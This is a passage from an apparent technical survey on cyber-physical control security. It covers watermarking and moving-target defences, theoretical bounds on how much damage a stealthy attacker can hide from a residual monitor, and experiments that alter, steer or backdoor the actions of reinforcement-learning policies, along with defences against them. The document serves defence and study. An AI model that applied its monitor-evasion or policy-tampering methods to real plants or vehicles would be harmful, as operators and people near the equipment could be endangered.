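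With a 10% increase in control cost, the typical temperature deviation rises only from 0.109 to 0.111 degrees. Typical command movement rises more, from 0.34 to 0.40 degrees, so the increase mainly affects the actuator, which has to move more and may wear out sooner. The 20-minute figure represents about 1,200 readings. Collecting that many at the cooling policy's pace would take four days, so a watermark for that plant belongs in the faster local loops.

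Watermarks cannot be used on many machines. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a small random signal cannot be added to on-off control, which is common in water treatment. They applied their watermark to a motorised valve that can open to any percentage, and designed it so that consumers would still get the water they had requested. Several of the cooling policy's commands switch machines on or off, so they cannot be watermarked this way either.

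Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the loss of control performance that watermarking causes. Liu and colleagues describe periodic watermarks, which disturb the plant only part of the time, and an algorithm that learns the plant's parameters while it generates the watermark. They also report that the best watermark for a given performance loss can change all the commands together in a fixed proportion. Such a watermark is efficient against replay, but it doesn't directly test any command it leaves unchanged. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) makes the watermark from a randomly weighted, delayed copy of the state estimate. The paper applies this method to a temperature-control example and calls it promising for both detection and control, though it makes the analysis much more complicated.

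A different design watermarks the sensor readings instead, which avoids the loss of control performance. In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020), filters alter the sensor outputs before they cross the network. A matching filter at the receiving end restores the original readings, so the controller works as before if nobody has interfered. This protects data in transit, but Griffioen and colleagues warn that coding the sensor data can fail against someone with physical access to the sensors, and against some zero-dynamics attacks, which leave the readings genuine.

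### Changing the plant's dynamics

Zero-dynamics and covert attackers both need a model of the plant. Griffioen and colleagues propose a moving target defence, which denies them that model by changing the plant's parameters at random, in a sequence known to the monitor but not to the attacker. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues class both this defence and watermarking as active detection, because the defender alters the system to reveal attacks that would otherwise stay hidden. A watermark changes only the input, whereas a moving target changes the model that the attacker needs for the cancellation. The theorem about active monitors therefore doesn't cover moving target defences.

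The simplest version switches the plant between a limited number of modes. The attacker may know all the modes but not which one is active, and false readings calculated for the wrong mode do not match the monitor's model. With suitable modes, the monitor can also identify which sensors are giving false readings. But some modes will control the plant less well than others, so the defence reduces average control performance for as long as it runs.

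Another version adds an extra system with its own sensors, without changing the plant or its controller. The plant's state affects this extra system through links that change at random. Tampering with the plant therefore disturbs the extra readings, and the attacker cannot falsify those convincingly without knowing the current links. An attacker could learn something about the links by watching the extra sensors, so Griffioen and colleagues add to those readings a random nonlinear term that stays near zero in normal operation and becomes large once the plant leaves its usual range.

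The designs were tested in simulations of the four-tank process. The simulated attacker added 0.2 volts to the pump commands, subtracted the predicted effect from the readings, and guessed the secret values. The chi-square statistic rose far above its normal level. In a separate test with 0.3 volts, the estimated lowest average value that a well-informed attacker could achieve was still well above the usual alarm thresholds.

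The extra system would be harder to build than to simulate. In the simulation, it was a tub under the tanks whose length and width kept changing. The paper also suggests electronic circuits with variable components, or existing by-products such as waste heat. The random sequence comes from a seed that works like a cryptographic key, so an attacker who steals the seed from the monitor can predict every change. If the owner can install a few sensors that the attacker cannot reach, those are probably a cheaper defence, so a moving target makes most sense where one intruder could falsify every reading.

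## How much damage can hide in ordinary noise

Tampering can go unnoticed even in a plant without zero dynamics if the effect on the residual resembles the ordinary variation that a monitor has to tolerate. In the running example, with the disturbances and sensor errors from the watermark calculation, the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.135 degrees when there is no attack, so a single residual of 0.1 degrees is almost no evidence of one.

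Urbina and colleagues measured how much damage particular detectors allow. Bai and colleagues looked for a limit on damage that holds for every possible detector when the attacker can alter commands but not sensor readings.

### Detection as a choice between two hypotheses

After k readings, the monitor has to decide whether the plant is operating normally or under attack. Two probabilities describe how well it does this. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm if there isn't. The two are equal for any monitor that ignores the readings, such as one that raises the alarm at random or one that always raises it. Such a monitor is useless, even if it detects every attack.

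Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no monitor can detect it better than by guessing, and they prove that such an attack cannot worsen the controller's estimate of the plant. An attacker who wants to degrade the estimate therefore has to leave some statistical trace.

Their second definition, ε-stealthiness, measures how faint the trace is. Suppose an owner insists on detecting at least 95% of attacks. As readings accumulate, the monitor can meet that requirement with fewer and fewer false alarms. An attack is ε-stealthy if, for every monitor that meets the requirement,

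lim sup −(1/k) log pₖ ≤ ε

where pₖ is the false-alarm probability after k readings. In the long run, then, the false-alarm probability cannot fall faster than e^(−εk). The smaller ε is, the harder the attack is to detect.

### Evidence per reading

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. If p is the distribution of readings under attack and q is the normal one, it is

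D(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] dy

For each possible reading, the logarithm compares how likely that reading is under attack with how likely it is in normal operation. The integral averages this over the readings that the attack produces, which gives the average evidence of an attack, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For a fixed detection rate, the lowest achievable false-alarm probability falls exponentially with the number of readings, at a rate equal to the divergence per reading (the Chernoff–Stein lemma). An ε-stealthy attack therefore gives a detector at most ε nats of evidence per reading on average.

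Bai and colleagues show that the evidence of tampering consists of how far each residual's distribution departs from its usual form and how well earlier residuals predict later ones. Normally, earlier residuals don't predict later ones at all. A good monitor should test for both, because residuals that look ordinary one at a time can still form a suspicious pattern.

Suppose tampering shifts the mean of a normally distributed residual by 0.1 standard deviations and changes nothing else. A shift of μ standard deviations provides an average of μ²/2 nats of evidence per reading, which here is 0.005. A false-alarm probability of one in a million requires about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, so the monitor needs roughly 13.8/0.005, or 2,800, readings. Collecting them takes about 46 minutes at one reading a second, but almost ten days at the cooling policy's rate of one every five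 minutes.

In the running example, a constant offset of about 0.08 degrees on every command would cause this shift. It would change the water temperature by less than 0.03 degrees, so the owner would lose very little while the monitor collected evidence.

The figure of 2,800 is approximate because the lemma describes the limit as the number of readings grows. The figure is also the same whether the owner wants to detect half of all attacks or nearly all of them. By exact calculation for this simple shift, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million, an owner with 2,800 readings detects the shift about 70% of the time. Detecting it 50% of the time takes about 2,260 readings, and 95% takes about 4,100.

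Even those numbers are for a monitor that has been given the size of the shift, its start time and the exact normal average of the residual. Having the exact average is the least realistic of these assumptions, because a building thermometer can easily drift by 0.08 degrees, which would shift the residual as much as the false commands. Beyond some point, more readings only strengthen the evidence that the residual has shifted slightly, without showing whether an attacker or an old thermometer is the cause.

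### A limit on the extra error

The main theorem limits how much an ε-stealthy attack can worsen the observer's predictions:

P̃ ≤ tr(PW) + N [δ(ε/N) − 1]

P̃ is the average squared error in the predicted readings during the attack, over unlimited time. It measures each error relative to the normal size of the residuals. P is the covariance of the estimation error without an attack, and W = CᵀΣ⁻¹C converts it to the same scale, so tr(PW) is the normal value of P̃. N is the number of sensor readings at each step. The function δ(x) is the solution, at least 1, of

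δ = 2x + 1 + log δ

The second term, the extra error, depends only on ε and the number of sensors, not on how the plant behaves. But it is measured relative to the normal residuals, so on a noisier plant an attacker can cause a larger error in degrees or bars.

The table applies the theorem to the running example, at one reading a second. The middle column uses the same rough estimate as before.

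| ε, in nats per reading | Time to reach a false-alarm probability of one in a million | Largest typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.101 degrees |
| 0.001 | 4 hours | 0.106 degrees |
| 0.005 | 46 minutes | 0.113 degrees |
| 0.1 | 2 minutes | 0.156 degrees |
| 1 | 14 seconds | 0.272 degrees |

Ordinary noise can hide very little damage in this plant. Even an attack that a good monitor could identify in 15 seconds raises the typical error by less than 0.2 degrees. Hidden attacks would be more worrying in a machine whose ordinary residuals are already close to the deviation that would damage it.

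When ε is small, the extra squared error is roughly 2√(Nε). Cutting ε to a hundredth of its value therefore cuts the extra error only to a tenth, so an attacker can become much harder to detect and still do comparatively large damage. At ε = 0.005, the theorem allows about 15 times as much extra squared error as the steady shift in the earlier example, which produces the same amount of evidence. A steady shift is far from the worst case, and an owner who tests only for steady shifts could underestimate the risk.

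Bai and colleagues tested the bound on two made-up plants. The first had four states, two commands and two sensor readings. It was right-invertible, which roughly means that suitable commands can produce any desired pattern in the readings. For such plants they prove that an attack can reach the bound exactly, so nobody can tighten it. In the test, the permitted error rose almost linearly with ε once ε was large, as the theory predicts.

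The second plant had five states, two commands and three readings. Two commands cannot steer three readings independently, and the tested attack caused an error somewhat below the bound but still fairly close to it. Having one more sensor than commands therefore probably doesn't limit the damage much.

They also found that observing the plant's state gives an attacker no advantage with respect to this bound. The only information the attacker needs from the running plant is the command the controller issued.

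### Attacks that last a limited time

The theorem averages over unlimited time, so it works for attacks that last for months but gives an owner no assurance about brief, violent ones. If false commands wreck a pump in ten minutes and then stop, both the evidence and the extra error approach zero when averaged over the years that follow. The attack would count as ε-stealthy for any ε above zero, however obvious it was at the time.

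Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, point out that the definition also allows the total evidence to grow steadily, so a monitor may eventually detect a long attack. They propose a stricter definition, in which the best monitor's detection probability cannot exceed its false-alarm probability by more than ε, however long it runs. An attack meets this definition if its total divergence never exceeds log[1/(1 − ε²)]. For ε = 0.1, that is about 0.01 nats for the entire attack. The shift of 0.1 standard deviations would reach this limit in two readings.

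Other results hold for any length of time. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use the inequality

false-alarm probability + miss probability ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

where D is the total divergence so far. After 100 readings of the same small shift, D is 0.5, so the two probabilities add up to at least one half for every possible test. For the first minute or two, then, no software can identify this attack reliably. Patil and colleagues caution that KL divergence may not be the right measure of stealthiness over short periods, and they leave the search for a better one to future work.

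### Nonlinear and unstable plants

Bai and colleagues' result holds for any control law, but it assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise. Patil and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity and measure harm more directly, by counting crashes. They simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a target without entering an unsafe area, and a car that had to stay on the road. The attacker could add a bias to the random disturbance acting on the commands, and balanced the harm against the KL divergence.

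Without an attack, none of the 100 plotted runs of either vehicle ended in a crash. Some runs under attack did, and the share rose when the attacker put less weight on staying hidden. When the controller used a policy designed for the worst attack of this kind, the first vehicle avoided the unsafe area and the car reached the finish line without leaving the road. These results are encouraging, but a real controller would have less information than the simulated one, which had access to the vehicle's full state and to how the attacker weighed harm against detection.

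If the attacker can falsify readings, noise may not limit the damage at all. Khazraei and Pajic study nonlinear plants, such as some aircraft, that are unstable without control but are normally stabilised by a controller. They prove that an attacker who fully knows the system and can falsify every sensor's readings can push such a plant arbitrarily far from its safe region, while keeping detection as close to random guessing as desired. This result is consistent with the theorem for false commands, which assumes genuine readings. An owner of an unstable machine should therefore protect the sensors before relying on any calculation of how much damage noise can hide.

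In later work, *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) considers attackers with different amounts of knowledge. It also shows that, if the control loop including its estimator is stable in a suitable sense, the state estimate under attack converges to what it would have been without the attack, so the estimate can look normal even when the plant's actual state is not.

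### Harm other than estimation error

A prediction error is at most an early sign of harm. The theorem includes only errors in quantities that have sensors, so a large error in an unmeasured temperature is included only to the extent that it affects a measured quantity. The theorem also has no term for wear.

Anand and colleagues simulate seven connected tanks. The operator wants to keep the level in tank 6 steady but has a sensor only in tank 1. False pump commands disturb tank 6 considerably while the detector on tank 1 stays below its threshold. The simulation has no noise, so it illustrates the choice of measure rather than the size of the effect.

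Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, measure how far an attack moves the plant's state from where it would otherwise have been. They calculate the smallest KL divergence per reading that an attack can produce while moving the state by a given amount. Their formula uses power spectra, which describe how much of a signal's variation is slow and how much is fast. An attack is easiest to hide at the frequencies where the readings already fluctuate most. The analysis covers only stable linear plants with one command, one state and one sensor.

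Their monitor checks the readings without access to the issued commands, so it treats ordinary changes in the commands as noise, which makes an attack easier to hide. A monitor that also received each command could remove this source of noise, as in Urbina and colleagues' power-grid simulation.

In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) measure damage by control cost, the quantity that an LQG controller minimises, over a fixed period. Their attacker can disturb both the plant and its readings. They note that the equation for the uncertainty in a Kalman filter's estimate doesn't involve the attack. The calculated uncertainty is therefore the same with or without an attack, so an owner can't use it to detect one.

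None of these measures shows when equipment will break. Anand and colleagues review an approach that comes closer, which calculates every state an undetected attacker could drive the plant into and checks whether any of them is unsafe. The exact calculation is difficult, so researchers often enclose the reachable states in a simpler shape, such as an ellipsoid. That shape can be much too large, which may make a safe plant appear vulnerable. For a chiller or a pump, wrongly judging the plant vulnerable is usually better than assuming it is safe because the average error is small.

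### Imperfect models

The theorem assumes that the monitor and the attacker both have an exact model and the same knowledge of the noise. In practice, either side's model may be wrong.

In Fang and Zhu's setting, an attacker can design the worst-case attack knowing just how the plant's readings relate to its commands and what the readings' normal spectrum is. Someone who had recorded a plant for long enough might be able to estimate both.

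Dong and Teixeira show what model errors do to the monitor, although they study false readings rather than false commands. For a simulated six-room building, they design observers to maximise the KL divergence produced by the least detectable constant bias. They use the divergence at a single moment, so they do not need an unlimited record. With an ordinary Kalman filter, the worst-case bias crossed the alarm threshold when it began but soon fell back below it. A randomly chosen bias with the same effect on the estimate stayed above the threshold.

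A later test introduced errors into the model and compared the Kalman filter with an observer designed for long-run detection. The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm.

| Model error | Kalman filter: false alarms | Kalman filter: average delay | Long-run observer: false alarms | Long-run observer: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 43.7 readings | 0.50% | 25.0 readings |
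| 15% | 0.60% | 42.2 readings | 1.32% | 23.8 readings |
| 20% | 4.02% | 39.0 readings | 8.00% | 20.9 readings |

With a good model, the new observer detects the attack much sooner than the Kalman filter at the same false-alarm rate, but when the model error is 20%, it raises twice as many false alarms. At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 8% would mean almost five false alarms a minute. Dong and Teixeira attribute the shorter delays in the last row mainly to the larger fluctuations that a wrong model causes, so these delays are not an improvement. An owner should therefore check the model against recent data before making a monitor more sensitive.

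## Experiments that alter the actions of learned policies

Researchers who work on learned policies have mostly studied how badly a trained policy performs when someone changes its commands, whereas theorists usually take the controller as given and ask what a monitor can detect. In a typical experiment, the policy controls a simulated machine, and a second program alters each command before the simulator carries it out. The researchers compare the policy's total reward, the score it learned to maximise, with and without the tampering. They call the commands actions and the tampering an action-space attack. The policy still receives genuine inputs, unlike in the larger literature on altered camera images and sensor readings.

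### Changes limited in size and time

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the early experiments. The main task was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a policy fires a main engine and side engines to land a craft on a pad. The attacker could change every command, knew the policy's neural network completely, and could test changes in a copy of the simulation. The policy had no active defence.

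The team gave the attacker a budget for the total change to the policy's actions over five or ten steps. One version of the attack divided the budget evenly across the steps and considered only one step at a time. The other planned several steps ahead and could divide the budget unevenly. Random changes with the same budget served as a baseline.

Each engine's command ranges from −1 to 1, and the budgets allowed an average change of 0.3 to 1.0 per step. With the smallest budget over five steps, only the planned attack lowered the policy's score. With the largest, the planned attack lowered it severely and the simpler attack also had a clear effect. Both attacks were generally weaker when the same budget was spread over ten steps. Planned attacks also did more harm in most tests on simulated walking and hopping robots, and some episodes on two of the robots went almost normally under the simpler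 attack.

Timing matters partly because feedback counteracts small, steady changes. In the running example, the controller halves any deviation at each step. Suppose an attacker can change the commands by 10 degrees in total over ten steps. Adding 1 degree at every step leaves the water about 0.2 degrees from its target, but adding all 10 at once moves it by 1 degree before the controller can respond. An owner who limits only the average change could therefore still allow the more damaging attack.

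The size of a change to a command also does not reliably indicate its physical effect. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) uses the same lander and describes its engines in more detail. The main engine is off for any command from −1 to 0 and runs at half power or more for any command above 0, so a change of 0.1 can take it from off to half power. The cooling policy's commands are either on or off, so they cannot be changed by a small amount.

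In one lander episode, the craft touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out. Most of the changes to its actions affected the main engine. Lee and colleagues suggest using such results to find a machine's most vulnerable actuators, which would help an owner decide which to protect first. The episode also shows that reward is a weak measure of harm, since the lander wasted fuel and lost points but didn't crash.

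Lee and colleagues didn't study whether anyone would notice their changes, and left a measure of detectability to future research, although a survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes their work as covert manipulation. The changes averaged 15–50% of the command range, so a monitor with the issued commands and genuine readings would probably detect many of them.

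### Steering a policy to a chosen goal

Lowering a policy's score is easier than making it do something specific. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an attacker could send a simulated robot to a different destination. Each policy had learned to drive to randomly placed goals. In the Point-Goal task, the robot moves forwards or backwards and turns. In Car-Goal, it has two separately driven wheels and is harder to control.

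The attacker was a second learned policy, trained on a working copy of the first policy and its environment. The attack required no knowledge of the network's internals. Unlike the 2019 study, this one set no explicit limit on the changes, so its results don't show how small a successful change can be.

The researchers trained two kinds of attacker. One received the robot's sensor readings and commands, and the other received only the commands. Both also received the distance to the attacker's goal. The table shows the average number of goals reached per 1,000-step episode, with the two goals at least 0.5 units apart. A new pair of goals appeared whenever the robot reached either one.

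| Task | What the attacker saw | Attacker's goals reached | Policy's own goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Readings and commands | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Point-Goal | Commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Car-Goal | Readings and commands | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Car-Goal | Commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Moving the attacker's goals further from the policy's made little difference to the Point-Goal attacker that saw only commands, which still reached 11.3 of its own goals per episode when they were at least 1.5 units away. In Car-Goal, results for the same kind of attacker varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.5, because only some of the policies were easy to steer.

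Surprisingly, the attacker that saw only the commands did better than the one that also saw the sensor readings. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contained enough information and that the readings acted as noise during training. An attacker with both could in principle ignore the readings and do at least as well, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of training rather than an advantage of knowing less. Even so, an owner may not be able to prevent this kind of attack by keeping sensor readings secret.

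Getting a copy of the trained policy and an accurate simulator could be a bigger obstacle for an attacker. Each attacker trained for five million steps, which is practical in a fast simulation. The same training on the real plant would take about 48 years, because the cooling policy makes one decision every five minutes. The simulator and the copy of the policy are therefore worth protecting, even if neither is connected to the equipment.

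### Why an uncorrupted policy resists

Lee and colleagues argue that altering actions is harder than altering observations. A policy that receives false readings may keep choosing harmful commands, but a well-trained policy with genuine readings corrects for an altered action at the next step.

This is the same feedback effect as in the cooling plant, but a learned policy can correct an error only if it has learned what to do in the machine's new position. Tan and colleagues warn that learned policies can diverge badly once they enter an undesirable sequence of states, so an altered command may lead a policy into states its training never covered.

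The 2020 study also found large differences between policies trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues trained 15 pairs of policy and attacker in Car-Goal in addition to the original five, and counted how often each policy issued a command at the limit of its range. Policies that often issued such commands were harder to steer.

Arithmetic may explain this result, which the paper doesn't derive from theory. If a policy issues 0.2 and an attacker subtracts 0.5, the applied command is −0.3 and the machine moves the other way. If the policy issues 1, subtracting 0.5 only weakens the movement, and adding 0.5 has no effect because the actuator is already at its limit.

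Running every actuator at full power isn't necessarily a good defence. The authors warn that such on-off behaviour increases friction and fatigue and shortens the life of equipment. In a pump or compressor, it could cause the same wear as an attack. It may also make the policy more vulnerable to false readings, since earlier research found that policies whose commands change smoothly with their observations withstand those better.

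### Tampering while the policy is still learning

Tampering during training can have a more lasting effect, because the policy learns from the results of the altered commands. Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this on small simulated tasks, including a slider that moves along a rail and a vehicle on a flat surface. The attacker chose a target behaviour and interfered only when the policy departed from it, so that departures seemed to lead to low rewards.

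After training, the team measured how many of the policy's commands were close to the target behaviour. In the slider task, at least 98.6% of commands differed from the target by no more than about 3% of the command range. In the vehicle task, which used a wider margin, about 99% of commands were close enough for policies trained with TD3, a common algorithm, but only 71–73% for those trained with DDPG, an older one.

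For DDPG, an attacker with full knowledge of the task did somewhat better, at 77–84%. For the other combinations, knowing the task in advance made little difference.

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of commands the attacker has to change. Under their assumptions, including that the target isn't the worst possible behaviour, this number grows more slowly than the number of training steps. As the policy adopts the target behaviour, the attacker has less reason to interfere.

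This makes the attack hard to find later. The tampering may have stopped by the time the policy is in use, in which case the equipment receives the same commands the policy issues, and a monitor on the actuation channel would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the training records, provided they include both the issued and the applied commands.

A backdoor is a related threat, in which an attacker plants a harmful behaviour during training and activates it later. *UNIDOOR* (2025) tested this on six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. In that task, the policy kept the pole up for an average of 495 steps normally but only about 10 when the backdoor was active, fewer than a policy that acts at random. A good score in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with the training.

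### Training a policy to expect altered actions

Researchers have tried to make policies more robust by altering their commands during training on purpose. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two ways to formulate the problem. Let u be the policy's command, u′ the command an adversary would prefer, and ũ the command applied. In the probabilistic version, the adversary occasionally takes over completely:

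ũ = u with probability 1 − α, and ũ = u′ with probability α

In the noisy version, the adversary shifts every command a little:

ũ = (1 − α)u + αu′

The policy learns to perform as well as it can against the worst adversary of the chosen kind. Suppose α is 0.1 and the permitted range for chilled water is 5 to 10 °C. The probabilistic adversary replaces one setpoint in ten, on average, with any value in that range. The noisy adversary can alter every setpoint, but can move a setpoint of 7 °C only to between 6.8 and 7.3 °C. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic adversary to a sudden push and the noisy one to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

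The probabilistic version of the problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it issues the same command whenever it is in the same state, but the best policy for the noisy version may have to choose its commands partly at random. The team's practical algorithm still searched only for deterministic policies in both cases.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, worked out the probabilistic version for small problems with a limited number of states and actions. At each step, the best achievable value of a state is

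V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s, a) + α minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the policy's expected long-run reward if command a takes effect in state s. The first term is the value of the best command and the second is the value of the worst, each weighted by how often that command occurs.

A made-up example shows why the equation leads robust policies to behave cautiously. In one state, the best command is worth 10 and the worst −100. In another, the best is worth 6 and the worst 4. An ordinary policy would prefer the first state. If one command in ten may be the worst possible, the first state is worth −1 and the second 5.8, so a robust policy prefers the second. A cooling policy trained this way might use more energy to keep the water further from its limits.

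Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs close to the minimum possible training data. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed grows roughly as SAH³/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best robust performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about the same number, so robustness need not require much more data in small problems. The guarantee doesn't apply to the neural networks that control a robot or a cooling plant.

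Tessler and colleagues used neural networks on simulated robots. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on a hopping robot and chose 0.1 for the other tasks. In most tasks, policies from both versions outperformed ordinary ones, even when nobody disturbed them. Tessler and colleagues think the adversary acted as regularisation, which keeps a policy from relying too closely on the exact conditions it trained in.

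An important exception was pole balancing, where policies from the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary ones, possibly because an adversary that is too strong prevents the policy from learning to balance. The settings were also taken from the hopping robot task and may not have suited this one.

These tests provide less evidence about deliberate tampering than the training method suggests, because the researchers evaluated the finished policies with different robot masses and with commands replaced at random. An intelligent attacker wouldn't choose commands at random, and later experiments show how much this difference matters.

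### What robustness costs in normal operation

Tan and colleagues trained lander policies against an attacker who knew the network and could change the commands by up to 1 unit at each step, half the range of one engine's command. They used two rules for dividing the change between the engines, one that tended to concentrate it on a single engine and one that spread it more evenly. On their scale, a score below 1 means the lander crashed or flew away, and a score above 2.5 means it landed and switched its engines off.

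| Type of change | Policy | Score without tampering | Score with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Concentrated | Robust | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Spread out | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Spread out | Robust | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The robust policies withstood the tampering almost completely. Training against concentrated changes did not lower the score in normal operation, but training against spread-out changes lowered it by about a fifth. Oddly, both robust policies scored higher with tampering than without it. Their commands had been altered at every step of training, so they may have been less well trained for undisturbed flight. Real equipment operates without an attacker nearly all the time, which is a good reason to include plenty of undisturbed training.

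Defending against a targeted attacker was harder. Lee and colleagues (2020) tried three training schemes, and the only one that worked was to continue training an already trained policy with an attacker present. The number of the attacker's goals reached per episode fell from 10.8 to 6.0 and the number of the policy's own goals rose from 1.0 to 5.7, so the attacker still succeeded about as often as the policy did.

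The paper's conclusion describes performance under normal conditions as comparable, but its supplementary results show an 18% drop, from 11.5 goals to 9.4. Success also depended heavily on the random starting point of training. According to the paper, an attacker trained on one version of a policy would probably do poorly after the policy had changed substantially. If so, part of the improvement may come from the attacker being out of date, and an attacker retrained on the new version could regain some of its effectiveness.

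*Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a similar objection to an earlier defence for self-driving cars. The defence's designers had trained it against one learned attacker and hadn't reported how it copes with tampering of a different frequency, size or pattern. An owner who uses adversarial training should therefore reserve some kinds of tampering for testing.

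### Preparing for the worst possible change

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a separate attacker. The method keeps two estimates of future reward, one assuming normal operation and the other assuming the worst permitted change to every later command. The policy learns to maximise a weighted mixture of the two. When improving one estimate would worsen the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each adjustment. Policies trained without this step generally scored lower.

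The team trained the policies for maximum changes of 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the task. These are 5–15% of the command range, much smaller than the changes in the lander experiments. The team tested the policies with random changes, with the largest permitted changes in random directions, and with two attacks that deliberately chose harmful changes. The strongest attack used an estimate of worst-case reward that the researchers had trained separately for each policy, so an attacker would need extensive access to use it.

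The table compares standard TD3 policies with those from the two training methods on four simulated robots. Each cell gives the average score without tampering and then the score under the strongest attack. The column for the 2019 methods uses the better of Tessler and colleagues' two versions in each test.

| Robot | Standard training | 2019 methods | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
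| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

The strongest attack lowered the standard policies' scores by 70–87%, while random changes lowered them by only 1–32%. A policy that passes a test with random noise can therefore still fail badly when an attacker chooses the changes.

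In these tests, the new method scored highest in every cell of the results table, with no loss in normal operation. But its policies still lost more than half their score under the strongest attack. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the new policy being better overall. Under attack, it kept 27% of its normal score, slightly less than the standard policy's 30%.

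The 2019 methods did much worse in Nie and colleagues' experiments than in Tessler and colleagues', especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues built on DDPG and used it as their baseline, while Nie and colleagues compared the methods with the newer TD3. Differences in tuning may also have contributed. The results are still a warning that a robust training method can ruin normal performance on a task it wasn't tuned for.

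### Drones, vehicles and legged robots

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, count completed missions and crashes instead of reward. They study a drone whose learned policy issues commands for pitch, roll, thrust and overall speed. After the policy issues these commands, the attacker can overwrite them in the drone's memory, either adding small biases that cause a gradual drift or making larger changes.

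One defence for drones puts a small neural network, called a monitor, between the policy and the actuators. The monitor receives the possibly altered command, a summary of the drone's recent movements and commands, and a prediction of where the drone should go next. It then estimates the policy's original command and sends that to the actuators. The first version of the monitor was trained with information about each attack, such as which command was false and for how long. A second version then learned to work without that information.

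When the attacker altered one command, the drone with this defence completed 95% of its missions and never crashed. A drone with an ordinary learned policy completed 40% and crashed in 47%. A third drone, which used ARMOR, a defence against false sensor data, completed 50% and crashed in 36%. When the attacker altered all four commands, the drone with this defence completed 67% of its missions and the other two completed none.

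Neither of the other two policies was built to withstand altered commands, so the comparison doesn't show whether correcting commands works better than the robust training described above. The defence also can't correct a change made after the command leaves the correcting network. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker can't modify the policy or the network, which they place in read-only memory. They claim only that the arrangement shortens the time during which a command is exposed.

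A network that rewrites commands could mistake a gust of wind or a worn propeller for an attack and replace a correct command with a wrong one. The equipment would then behave as if someone had tampered with the channel.

Experiments on legged robots have mostly altered something other than the policy's output. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found that even the best learned controllers for four-legged robots can fail under well-chosen sequences of small disturbances. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), they changed the commands given to the controller, its observations and the outside forces on the robot at the same time. The combination caused failures in cases where one type of disturbance alone did not. Testing each channel separately could therefore overestimate a robot's safety.

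False requests to a policy can be as disruptive as tampering with the commands it sends to the actuators. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) tested policies for a two-legged robot by requesting a walking speed of 0.5 metres a second and adding random variation to the request. At the highest level of variation, a policy without adversarial training succeeded in only 12% of runs, and a policy with it did significantly better. The argument that an uncorrupted policy resists tampering doesn't apply here, because the policy treats a false request as genuine and tries to follow it.

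Some policies trained against an adversary now run on real machines. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. During training, a learned adversary tries to destabilise the robot, within limits that keep its disturbances realistic. The policy sets target positions for the joints, and conventional controllers turn these into motor torques. Walking well after such training is a useful test, but it does not show how the robot would behave if someone altered its motor commands.

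### How close the tests come to real equipment

Experiments that alter a learned policy's output are still rare on real machines. Lee, Tan, Tessler, Nie and Luo, each with colleagues, ran their experiments in simulation, and the self-driving-car study leaves tests on real vehicles to future work. Teixeira and colleagues attacked real pumps and tanks, but a conventional controller ran them. Comparable tests on learned policies that run buildings or power grids are hard to find. Since the 2021 review by Huang and colleagues, new work on actuator attacks has mostly used simulated robots and vehicles.

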